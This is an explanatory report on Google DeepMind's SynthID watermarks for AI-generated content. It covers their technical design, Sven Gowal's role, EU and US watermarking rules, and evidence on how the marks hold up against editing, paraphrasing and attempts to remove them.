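# Watermarking as an AI governance tool: the debate around Sven Gowal's work on SynthID

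## What is SynthID, and what was Sven Gowal's part in it?

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of invisible watermarks for AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Each watermark is a signal hidden in the content that people do not notice but software can read. Someone who comes across a picture months later, outside the app that produced it, can still find out that a Google model made it. Google marks all the images its own models generate, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of more than ten billion marked images and video frames. The European Union's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI output, so SynthID's engineering choices now affect what regulators can reasonably ask for.

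Sven Gowal, a researcher at Google DeepMind, led the work on images. He and his colleague Pushmeet Kohli wrote the launch announcement, *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (29 August 2023), which offered the tool as a beta to some cloud customers using Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. Its acknowledgements name them as the project's leaders. They also led the video version, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). The technical paper on SynthID-Image, the image watermark, followed in October 2025. It lists its core contributors in random order and marks Gowal as lead.

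Gowal had a smaller part in the text watermark. Sumanth Dathathri and Kohli led that project, and Gowal is one of 24 authors on the *Nature* paper about it. He is not a listed author of *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the newest branch, for synthetic biology. All of these texts are joint work, so the views in them belong to all their authors.

Gowal came to watermarking from research on robustness, which is whether a neural network still gives the right answer after someone has tampered with its input. Most of the 33 publications listed under *Gowal, Sven* on ML Anthology are on this topic. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to give answers that could be proved robust, by computing bounds on the network's output for every possible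 small change to a picture's pixels. They cut the share of images without such a proof from 19.32% to 8.05% on a standard set of handwritten digits, but the share was still 93.87% on a reduced-resolution version of the much harder ImageNet photo collection.

### Provenance, detection and metadata

Gowal and his colleagues insist on distinguishing provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how it was made or changed, from the usual kind of AI detection, although people often call SynthID an AI detector. The usual detector is a classifier, a model trained on examples of human and machine work that estimates which kind a new item resembles. Gowal and his colleagues argue that classifiers are generally less reliable, and that even a perfect one would not identify which company's model made a picture. They also expect classification to get harder as generated images improve.

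Dathathri, See and colleagues note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that classifiers for detecting AI-generated text do poorly on material unlike their training data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often than other people's. A watermark avoids these problems because it is a signal added on purpose, so detecting it does not depend on machine output looking or reading differently from human work.

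SynthID can identify an AI-generated image only if the watermark was added to it. A picture without the mark may be a photograph, or it may come from a model whose maker never added one, and the decoder can't distinguish the two. The wording of the 2023 tool's results rightly reflected this limit. A negative result meant only that the image was unlikely to come from Imagen, and a middle result, "possibly detected", came with advice to treat the image with caution.

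The other obvious way to record provenance is to attach a written record to the file. The leading standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry body behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025), which has Gowal as its last author, explains how it works. The software that makes or edits an image writes a manifest, a record of the image's creation and later changes, and signs it with a secret key. The manifest includes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret key.

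The weakness is in how the manifest is attached to the image. If one bit of the image changes, the hash no longer matches, and if the manifest is deleted, nothing in the picture shows that it ever had one. This can happen without bad intent, since editing a file can lose the metadata and much of the web's existing infrastructure does not readily support manifests.

A watermark has roughly the opposite strengths. It is in the pixels, so it can survive the loss of the metadata and a good deal of editing, but the provider has to keep the detector's workings private because publishing them would help attackers. Anyone can now upload a file to Google's checking service, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, but this doesn't give them access to the decoder. Fairoze and colleagues looked for a scheme with both sets of strengths. They proved that one can exist in principle, but found that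 it needs a reliable way to compute whether two images look alike, and current methods are still too easy to fool. Gowal and his co-authors therefore recommend using both metadata and watermarks, and the C2PA group is considering using watermarks to reconnect images with lost manifests.

### How SynthID-Image works

SynthID-Image consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixels. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score indicating whether the watermark is present.

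The developers train the encoder $f$ and the decoder $g$ together. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a marked copy $f(x)$. The training program then applies a random alteration $\tau$ to the copy, such as cropping it, rotating it a few degrees or compressing it. The decoder receives the altered copy, which it should label $+1$ ("marked"), and the unmarked original, altered in the same way, which it should label $-1$. The program uses the decoder's errors on both to adjust the two networks. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to produce patterns that survive the alterations, and the decoder gets better at finding them.

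Gowal and colleagues write the objective like this:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\,\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images and random alterations, and $d$ measures how different two images look. The goal is to find the encoder and decoder that make the fewest mistakes on altered images, both marked and unmarked, while keeping the visible difference between an image and its marked copy below the limit $\epsilon$.

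Most of the difficulty lies in two parts of this formula. One is the average, which requires the networks to do well only on typical alterations. That is a much weaker demand than the proofs in Gowal's 2018 work, where the guarantee had to hold for every change within a fixed limit. The authors also discuss a worst-case version, in which an attacker chooses the alteration, and say that it "remains largely unsolved". They aim to make deliberate attacks difficult and expensive.

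The other is $d$, because no formula reliably captures what people see. Standard image-similarity metrics can miss a small but obvious blemish, so the team used them mainly to compare candidate models and left the final judgement to people. Team members viewed the original and the marked copy side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Outside raters saw one picture at a time and reported any flaws, which is closer to how users see these images. The team counted a mark as invisible if raters did not report flaws significantly more often in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. Logos, pixel art, black-and-white photographs and other images with large plain areas were the hardest to mark invisibly because they have little texture to hide a signal in. For some nearly uniform images, it may be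 best to add no mark.

After training, someone still has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked items that the detector recognises, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unwatermarked items that it wrongly flags. The paper's benchmark fixes the false positive rate at 0.1%, so a check of one million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand. The authors expect decoders eventually to run over most of what people share on the web, where even a very small error rate would produce many false accusations. They therefore also describe a system that can abstain when the score is unclear.

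### The payload, and what it costs

When several models or companies share a watermark, merely detecting it is of limited use for provenance. The mark therefore also carries a payload, a string of bits that can identify, for example, the company whose model made the image. The encoder takes both the picture and this payload, $c$, as inputs, and training penalizes each bit that the decoder gets wrong. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners and whose test results the paper reports, carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. That is far more than is needed to number companies or models, but the spare bits are useful for redundancy.

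If the decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of reading all 136 bits correctly is $0.99^{136}$, or about 25%. Gowal and colleagues therefore track accuracy both per bit and for the whole code, and recommend encoding the information redundantly so that it survives a few errors. They also train detecting the mark and reading the code as separate problems, so the decoder can report that a mark is present even when the picture is too damaged to read the code.

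A watermark can change an image's pixels only slightly, which forces a trade-off between robustness, image quality and payload size. A stronger signal survives heavier alteration, but people start to see it. A longer code divides the signal among more bits, so each bit is easier to lose. As the authors point out, the problem would be trivial if visibility did not matter, because one could print a large code across the picture. Google gave priority to quality, as much for commercial reasons as for technical ones. Teams that build image models want to show their best work, and they would not accept a watermark that spoiled it.

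### Why Google adds the mark afterwards

SynthID-Image is a post-hoc watermark, which an encoder adds after the content has been generated, without changing the generating model. Other researchers build the watermark into generation, for instance by putting a pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts. Some of these schemes are mathematically lossless, so they look better on quality alone.

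Gowal and colleagues chose a post-hoc mark over a built-in one largely for reasons of deployment. A built-in mark depends on the design of one model, and Google has many models and replaces them often. Every new version could need its own detector, and anyone checking a picture would have to run them all. With a post-hoc mark, one decoder can cover every present and future model, and the payload can record which model made the image. The compute needed for detection also matters, because Gowal and colleagues expect checks to outnumber new images by orders of magnitude, and some built-in schemes detect the mark slowly, by running the image generator in reverse. A separate encoder is also easier to test, update or switch off without involving the people who build the models.

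Post-hoc marking has drawbacks, though the authors judge them manageable. It always changes the picture a little, so it can only aim for a loss of quality that nobody notices. It also takes extra computation, with a target of a single-digit percentage of generation time. For still images the user has to wait for this step, since the encoder cannot start until the picture is finished, but for video and audio, generation and marking can largely overlap. An encoder trained to work on any image is also not the best possible one for a particular model's output. Finally, Google cannot easily retire an old encoder, because pictures that carry its mark stay in circulation and later decoders have to go on reading it, flaws included.

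This seems a good trade-off for a single company whose models keep changing, but the argument is weaker for the web as a whole. If each company adopts a different post-hoc watermark, anyone checking a picture will again have to run many detectors. The authors list handling several coexisting watermarks as unfinished work.

### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text watermarks text by steering a language model's choice of words as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Suppose it has written "The soup last night was" and gives "tasty" and "delicious" an equal chance. The system combines a secret key with the last few tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1. Say "tasty" gets 1 and "delicious" gets 0. The system then draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities and keeps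 the one with the higher score, settling ties at random. "Delicious" is now chosen only if both draws produce it, so its chance falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of "tasty" rises to 75%. In another context the scores may favour "delicious", and averaged over all possible scores each word keeps its original 50%. Dathathri and colleagues call the method Tournament sampling, because the full version repeats the contest in rounds with fresh scores each time, generally 30 rounds in their experiments. To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores with the key, without needing the language model, and takes their average, which should be higher for marked text than for unmarked text. Detection requires enough text and enough freedom in the wording, because the system can steer almost nothing when only one answer is correct, as with the capital of France.

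Steering could make the writing worse, so Dathathri and colleagues ran a live experiment in Gemini, Google's chatbot. They sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure, and users who see only one answer can't compare it with the other model's. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark also caused negligible delay, adding 0.57% to the time per token on Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google.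 After the live test, Google turned the watermark on for Gemini's regular traffic.

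## What have governments asked of watermarking, and why?

Governments first asked for watermarks as a voluntary measure. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to commitments on AI, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023).

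In the fifth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content through "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". They also promised tools for checking whether one of their systems had made a particular item. The mark had to identify the service or model, but not the user. Google launched the SynthID beta less than six weeks later, on 29 August, so it had presumably begun the work before it made the promise.

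The commitment was fairly narrow. It did not cover text, and it applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available, such as GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It exempted content easily recognised as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The words "or both" also meant a company could rely on metadata alone, and the document never defined "robust".

President Biden followed the commitments with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its goals included watermarking and clear labelling of AI-generated content, according to *Two Weeks In*, a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn of the next administration's first steps. That administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (NIST, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A new order then required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal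 Register, 2025). The companies' commitments were separate from the order, and nobody withdrew them.

### Did the companies keep their promise?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked the public record up to the end of 2024, by which time sixteen companies had signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point wherever its own publications showed it had done what it promised. Four questions were about marking: whether the company had a watermark or provenance system for audio, had one for images or video, offered a checking tool, and worked with others on a shared technical framework.

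The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score of the eight, at 92.2%, while companies averaged a little over 50% overall. But many companies got full scores only because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Google scored 100%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored zero.

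These scores show that most of the companies had built a system, but not how well it worked. A company could earn the point for images by documenting a system, without showing how much of its output carried a mark or how often the mark survived editing. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor companies. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and let the public verify it.

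### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the EU market, to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. This duty covers text, audio, images and video, and the technical solutions that providers use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted to help companies comply, reprints the article's wording. The article does not name a technology, so the law does not strictly require a watermark.

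Providers have to meet the four tests only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider does not seem to break the law merely because someone finds a way to remove its mark, if no affordable method would have resisted the attack. But the standard also seems to rise as methods improve, so a provider will find it harder to defend a weak watermark once others have shown that a much better one is practical. Published results on systems such as SynthID could therefore become evidence of what regulators may expect.

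The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). The European Commission's draft guidelines applied the rule to providers based outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. The draft generally left out routine edits such as spellchecking and changing a file's format. The Commission published the final version, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July.

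Article 50(2) began to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) gave providers of older systems until 2 December to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Most of the chatbots and image generators that people used that summer were in the older group, according to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026).

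The extension has ended, and the duty now covers both old and new systems. BriefTea's 2 December news brief, *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, wrongly suggests that all the transparency rules began that day.

### What the Code adds

The law's four adjectives leave much open to interpretation, and the Code is meant to make them workable. Six independent experts drafted it over three rounds of consultation, and it was published on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's explanatory page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply, since the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged it adequate, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way and may face closer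 scrutiny, as Garina points out.

The European Commission reports that 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026. They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, along with many small firms. Only six of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments had signed. Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Stability AI were among those that had not, although Article 50(2) applies to any of them that provides a generative system in the EU.

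The central requirement from Bontcheva and colleagues is that images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF carry two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique currently passes all four tests. Fairoze, Gowal and their co-authors had already made the same recommendation on technical grounds. The watermark can be added after generation, as with SynthID-Image, or during it. A company may also keep logs or fingerprints of its output to compare with suspicious files, but these do not replace the marks. If a company can later prove that one technique works as well as two, it may use that one alone.

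Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer that someone copies into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Some critics objected that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Google's live experiment in Gemini supports her claim for ordinary chatbot use.

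The drafters also give each of the four tests a more definite meaning:

- A solution is effective if people can get at the detection results and understand them. The Code sets no numerical measure for this.
- Reliability is about accuracy on content that nobody has altered. Companies must measure their error rates on varied samples, including material that their own systems did not make.
- Robustness means that detection still works after compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, or printing and scanning. Companies must also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content.
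- Interoperability means that people can detect AI-generated content whichever company's marking technique it carries.

A company has to pass these tests with all its marks combined, so a strong watermark can make up for fragile metadata. But the Code sets no maximum error rate, and recognised benchmarks do not exist yet. Until they do, companies may test against their own and document the results, which the authorities can review. The Code is more demanding than the White House commitments, which required no such documentation, but each company still has a lot of say over what counts as robust enough.

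### Detection, and the February 2027 deadline

A mark is useful only if someone can read it, so signatories must also provide a free detector. It must be open to the general public if they may come across the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get unlimited free use. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a company may limit its text detector to verified experts until the technology improves.

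A company must also delete an uploaded file as soon as the check is done and say whether a result comes from metadata or a watermark. If it replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise content marked for the old one. Gowal and his colleagues had listed this need to keep reading old marks as a drawback of their approach, and signatories have now committed to doing so.

The hardest requirement is probably interoperability, which is meant to spare people from running every company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have done at least one of four things: supported a standard interface that passes a query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, joined a consortium that runs a shared detector, or found another solution that works comparably well. The signpost is the simplest for users, but it adds another signal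 to the content, and Bontcheva and colleagues require that the chosen solution not weaken the other watermarks or create new risks of misuse.

### Why mark content at the source?

The first reason for these rules is that AI-generated content is hard to recognise afterwards. The Code's opening recitals note that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from human work, and its drafters did not consider classifiers and other forensic detectors mature enough to satisfy the law. The provider knows that its system made the item and can mark it before anyone shares it. The rules require a watermark as well as metadata in case the metadata is lost.

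There is also an economic reason to require watermarking from all providers. *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments*, a letter on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a business that uses a language model to write its marketing. The business may not want readers to find out, and it may worry that search engines will rank the text lower. A provider that watermarks its output could lose this customer to one that doesn't. Government pressure on all the major providers makes that less likely, and a binding rule should work better than a promise. Common standards would also lower costs for small companies, which could adopt an existing system instead of inventing one. The argument for requiring watermarks is weaker where people can get a model that doesn't add them, such as an open-weight model they can download.

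### Origin is not truth

The main objection to relying on watermarks is that knowing where content came from does not show whether it is true or harmful. An AI-generated diagram can be accurate, and a real photograph of one war can mislead people when it is captioned as another. A watermark detector would not flag that photograph. This is not a defect in SynthID-Image, because Gowal and his colleagues designed it to establish provenance.

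The Code's recitals list misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception together, but marking helps more with some of these harms than with others. If a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's daughter, a detected watermark would expose the lie by showing that the voice was generated. Marking helps less with a false claim about a vaccine, because readers need to know whether the claim is true, and it makes little difference whether a person or a model wrote it.

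Labels can also change how people treat accurate content. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage significantly less with media once they know AI made it. If so, disclosure may put people off an accurate AI-generated illustration as much as a deceptive one.

Another criticism is that people learn nothing from an invisible mark unless somebody checks for it. In October 2026 Brittney Ball, who writes about technical documentation, called this "Machine-Only Transparency". Ball argues that even when a provider complies fully with Article 50(2), a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat will not learn anything from the mark. She adds that most people cannot access the detectors. That claim seems too strong for images, because the Code requires public access to detectors when the public may see the content, but it is fairer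 for text.

Her main point still holds, since people will upload a picture to a detector only if they already suspect it. Article 50(4) separately addresses part of this problem by requiring visible disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. This duty applies to deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system to make such content, but not to everyone who passes it on. Pasquarelli expects providers will have to work with online platforms to show the marks to users.

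### Google's signature and its reservations

Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing the Code. Karen Massin, who runs Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, presented the decision as a continuation of the company's work on SynthID and C2PA metadata in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). Her statement gives the company's position, not that of Gowal or his co-authors.

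She also complained that adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still developing could work against Europe's own goals of competitiveness and simplification. She added that many overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures could confuse the people the rules are supposed to help.

The complaint about labels applies more to the visible disclosures under Article 50(4) and to labels that platforms add themselves. It has little to do with Article 50(2), because an invisible watermark puts nothing on the screen. The worry about timing is more relevant to watermarking, because signatories have to make their detectors work together by February 2027, and the drafters acknowledge that the necessary standards so far exist only for metadata.

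Google may also benefit from the rules. The Code lets a provider use another company's watermark and detector, and a firm with neither may find it cheaper to adopt SynthID than to build its own. Massin names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's effort to spread interoperable watermarking tools based on SynthID.

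## How well does SynthID survive editing and attack?

Most people who edit watermarked pictures crop, resize or compress them for ordinary purposes, but a few people want to remove the watermark or add it to pictures that AI did not make. SynthID-Image survives ordinary editing very well in its makers' own tests. There is much less evidence about deliberate attacks, and its makers do not promise that it will withstand them all.

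### Everyday editing

The main evidence on editing is a benchmark that Gowal and colleagues ran on SynthID-O, the partner variant. They watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and tested whether the decoder could still find the watermark after 30 kinds of alteration. They chose changes that anyone can make with a phone or social media app, such as rotating a picture, changing its brightness, applying a filter or pasting a logo over it. They used human judgement to limit the strength of the changes so that the content of each picture stayed recognisable.

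Gowal and his colleagues put seven publicly available watermarking models through the same test, including models from Adobe, Meta and Microsoft. Each detector had to use a single threshold for all alterations, because a detector in real use has no information about how a picture was altered. The threshold was set so that the false positive rate averaged 0.1% at the harshest settings. They argue that earlier tests neglected this constraint and so made watermarks look more robust than they were.

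When the strength of each alteration varied at random, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked pictures on average, and the best rival overall, Meta's WAM (Watermark Anything), detected 90.62%. At the harshest settings, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%. The table breaks down these harshest results by kind of alteration and gives the best rival for each.

| Alteration, at the harshest setting | SynthID-O | Best rival |
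|---|---|---|
| All 30 together | 99.72% | 83.37% (WAM) |
| Colour | 100.00% | 99.8% (StegaStamp) |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100.00% (StegaStamp, WAM) |
| Overlaid text and logos | 100.00% | 100.00% (several) |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 100.00% (StegaStamp) |
| Rotation and other spatial changes | 99.97% | 76.04% (WAM) |
| Several changes combined | 98.06% | 55.96% (WAM) |

SynthID-O's lead comes almost entirely from the last two rows. On noise, overlays and image quality, at least one older system does as well or very slightly better. But combined changes are common in practice, since someone who screenshots and reposts a picture will usually crop, resize and compress it.

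A high detection rate is less impressive if people can see the mark, so the team also compared how visible the eight watermarks were. They used 1,000 pictures generated by Imagen in 25 creative categories and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermark, half for marked pictures and half for unmarked ones. As an attention check, they added ten pictures with obvious flaws and threw out the ratings of anyone who caught fewer than 70% of them. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp the most, which helps explain why StegaStamp does so well in parts of the table. Two other rivals scored well on automated quality metrics but poorly in the human ratings.

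Reading the payload was harder than detecting the mark. After the harshest combined changes, SynthID-O's decoder got 89.46% of the bits right, or about 14 wrong bits out of 136. The test used no error correction, so a deployed system with a redundant code should do better.

These are strong results, but Google DeepMind was testing its own product on alterations it had picked. The team had compiled the list while developing SynthID-Image, so SynthID-O had presumably trained on most of these changes, while the rivals' makers had worked from other lists. Google also marks its own images with a different version. The benchmark used only photographs, which the team considers the most likely source of misinformation. The team warns that marks can be more fragile in logos, pixel art and other unusual images.

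Journalists have provided some outside support for SynthID's robustness. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) states its conclusion in the headline, and a French report on the article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to edits and compression. This coverage is useful confirmation, but it can't replace an independent run of the whole benchmark.

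### False alarms

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can make many of a detector's positive results wrong if few of the images it checks are watermarked. Suppose a detector with that rate checks a million images, of which only 1,000 are watermarked. It finds nearly all of the 1,000, but it also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000. About half of its positive results are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 99.9% of the images correctly.

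In general, if $p$ is the share of checked images that are marked, the share of positive results that are correct is

$$\frac{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If half of the million images were marked, the same detector would raise only about 500 false alarms against 500,000 correct finds. A fact-checker who uploads a picture that already looks suspicious is closer to this favourable case than a platform that scans everything its users post. For the platform in the first example to get its share of wrong flags down to about 1%, it would need a false positive rate of roughly 0.001%, a hundred times lower than the benchmark's.

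The 0.1% rate is a setting for comparing watermarks, and Google can choose a stricter one for the detectors it deploys. The abstaining system that Gowal and colleagues describe controls the error rate directly. It relies on a calibration set of unmarked images that the decoder has already scored. When a new picture $x$ gets the score $s(x)$, the system counts how many of the $n$ unmarked images $x_i$ scored at least as high:

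$$\rho_0(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

A small value means the score would be very unusual for an unmarked picture. With 9,999 calibration images, a picture that outscores all of them gets a value of 0.0001. If the detector flags only pictures with a value of 0.001 or less, it should wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked ones. The system also checks whether the score is unusually low compared with the scores of a set of marked images. If the two comparisons are inconclusive, the detector can return no verdict.

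This method has the advantage of assuming nothing about how the scores are distributed. Many earlier detectors treated the bits read from an unmarked picture as fair coin flips, which they usually aren't. But the error rate holds only if the pictures people check resemble the calibration set. Google can update that set without retraining the networks, for example when a new kind of image becomes popular. The detector is also likely to abstain on some heavily edited pictures, which are often the ones people most want to check.

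### Deliberate attacks

An attacker may want to remove a watermark, so that a fake passes as a real photograph, or to forge one. Forgery could do at least as much harm, because a culprit could point to a forged mark on a real photograph of a crime and dismiss the photograph as AI-generated.

Worst-case training remains largely unsolved, and Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible. They aim instead to make attacks by outsiders too resource-intensive to carry out at scale. How well this works depends on what the attacker can access. Removing the watermark is particularly easy with a copy of the decoder, which Google keeps private. A provider can also limit how many queries a detector accepts.

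This is a much weaker goal than the proofs of robustness to small changes that Gowal sought in 2018. Lowering the goal seems justified, because an attacker who wants to remove a watermark can make larger changes and may accept some visible damage to the picture. But making attacks harder works better against someone who wants to strip the mark from a million pictures than against someone who needs to do it once, and a political hoax may require only one convincing fake.

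SynthID's developers train the encoder to tie each mark to its image, so that a mark copied into another image should not work. A provider can also store fingerprints, which are compact numerical summaries of the images its models have made, and accept a watermark as genuine only if the image matches one of them. This makes forgery harder, but storing fingerprints costs money, and chance matches become more common as the database grows. The developers can also update the decoder when they learn of a new attack, although images already in circulation keep their old marks.

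The team tested SynthID-Image with attacks stronger than those they expected in practice. They do not publish the success rates, so outsiders can't judge how difficult an attack is. The EU's Code calls for signatories to assess watermark removal and copying, and the benchmark on everyday editing is not enough for that assessment.

Critics doubt that any invisible watermark can survive attack. Zhao and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, which Gowal and his co-authors cite, that invisible image watermarks are provably removable. In April 2026 a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, which could let people remove the watermark or add it to other images. Google denied that the project could do what Aloshdenny claimed.

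The dispute is partly about what counts as removal. In TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, a repost of an article from The Verge, Aloshdenny concedes that the tool could at best confuse the decoder until "it gives up", not delete the mark. For someone checking a picture, a confused decoder is not much more useful than a missing mark. But the journalist had not tried the tool and saw no sign that unskilled people could use it to remove or add marks, so the reverse-engineering claim is weak evidence that SynthID is broken.

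Google DeepMind (2024) said that SynthID was not built to stop motivated adversaries directly, though it could make AI-generated content harder to use for malicious purposes.

### Paraphrased text

A watermark is easier to remove from text than from an image, because anyone can reword a passage. Since SynthID-Text scores each word using the few tokens before it, replacing one word also disturbs the signal in the next few.

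A forensic evaluation from July 2026 measured how often paraphrasing removes text watermarks, to find out whether they could serve as evidence in court. It tested three methods, including SynthID-Text, with 15 prompts each and 846 valid paraphrase runs that kept the meaning of the text. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 98.3% of the SynthID texts that the detector had recognised beforehand. With the other two methods, it removed the mark every time.

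However, the researchers used a third-party implementation of SynthID-Text from the MarkLLM toolkit, not Google's own system. Its detector failed to recognise 80% of the marked texts before any paraphrasing, apparently because their scores fell in the range where it was set to abstain. If the runs were spread evenly across the three methods, the 98.3% figure is based on only about 60 runs. A better-tuned detector would probably recognise more of the original texts, and it might still recognise some of those after a light rewording.

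The SynthID setup also wrongly flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human-written texts as AI-generated, a worrying rate for a court case or a cheating inquiry. None of the three methods met more than two of the five Daubert factors, which US courts use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit.

The result for paraphrasing nevertheless matches what others expected. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a *Nature* editorial that called it "still comparatively easy" for a determined person to remove a watermark. Rewording is also an ordinary part of writing, so a student who rewrites a chatbot's answer to make it sound more natural may remove the mark without meaning to. This makes editing much harder to distinguish from an attack in text than in pictures.

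### What happens when people use it

Fact-checkers have used SynthID to expose several widely shared fakes. In the summer of 2026, an image that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in great distress in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X while he was largely out of public view. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the image. The watermark was still readable after users had shared the image as screenshots, which fits the benchmark's results on combined changes.

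By January, SynthID had exposed a fake arrest photo of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, before the case that The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* treats as the first. In September the mark showed that a picture of the British home secretary in a keffiyeh came from OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). Full Fact also found the mark in both the pictures and the sound of four fake videos of Muslims praying in British streets. Such cases don't show how often marks survive, because the detector can't distinguish a fake that has lost its mark from any other unmarked picture, so those fakes are missing from the reported successes.

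The best-known failures involved Gemini, which many people have used to check for the SynthID watermark. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the chatbot looks for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. A wrong answer can therefore come from either the decoder or the chatbot reporting its result, and the user may have no way to tell which.

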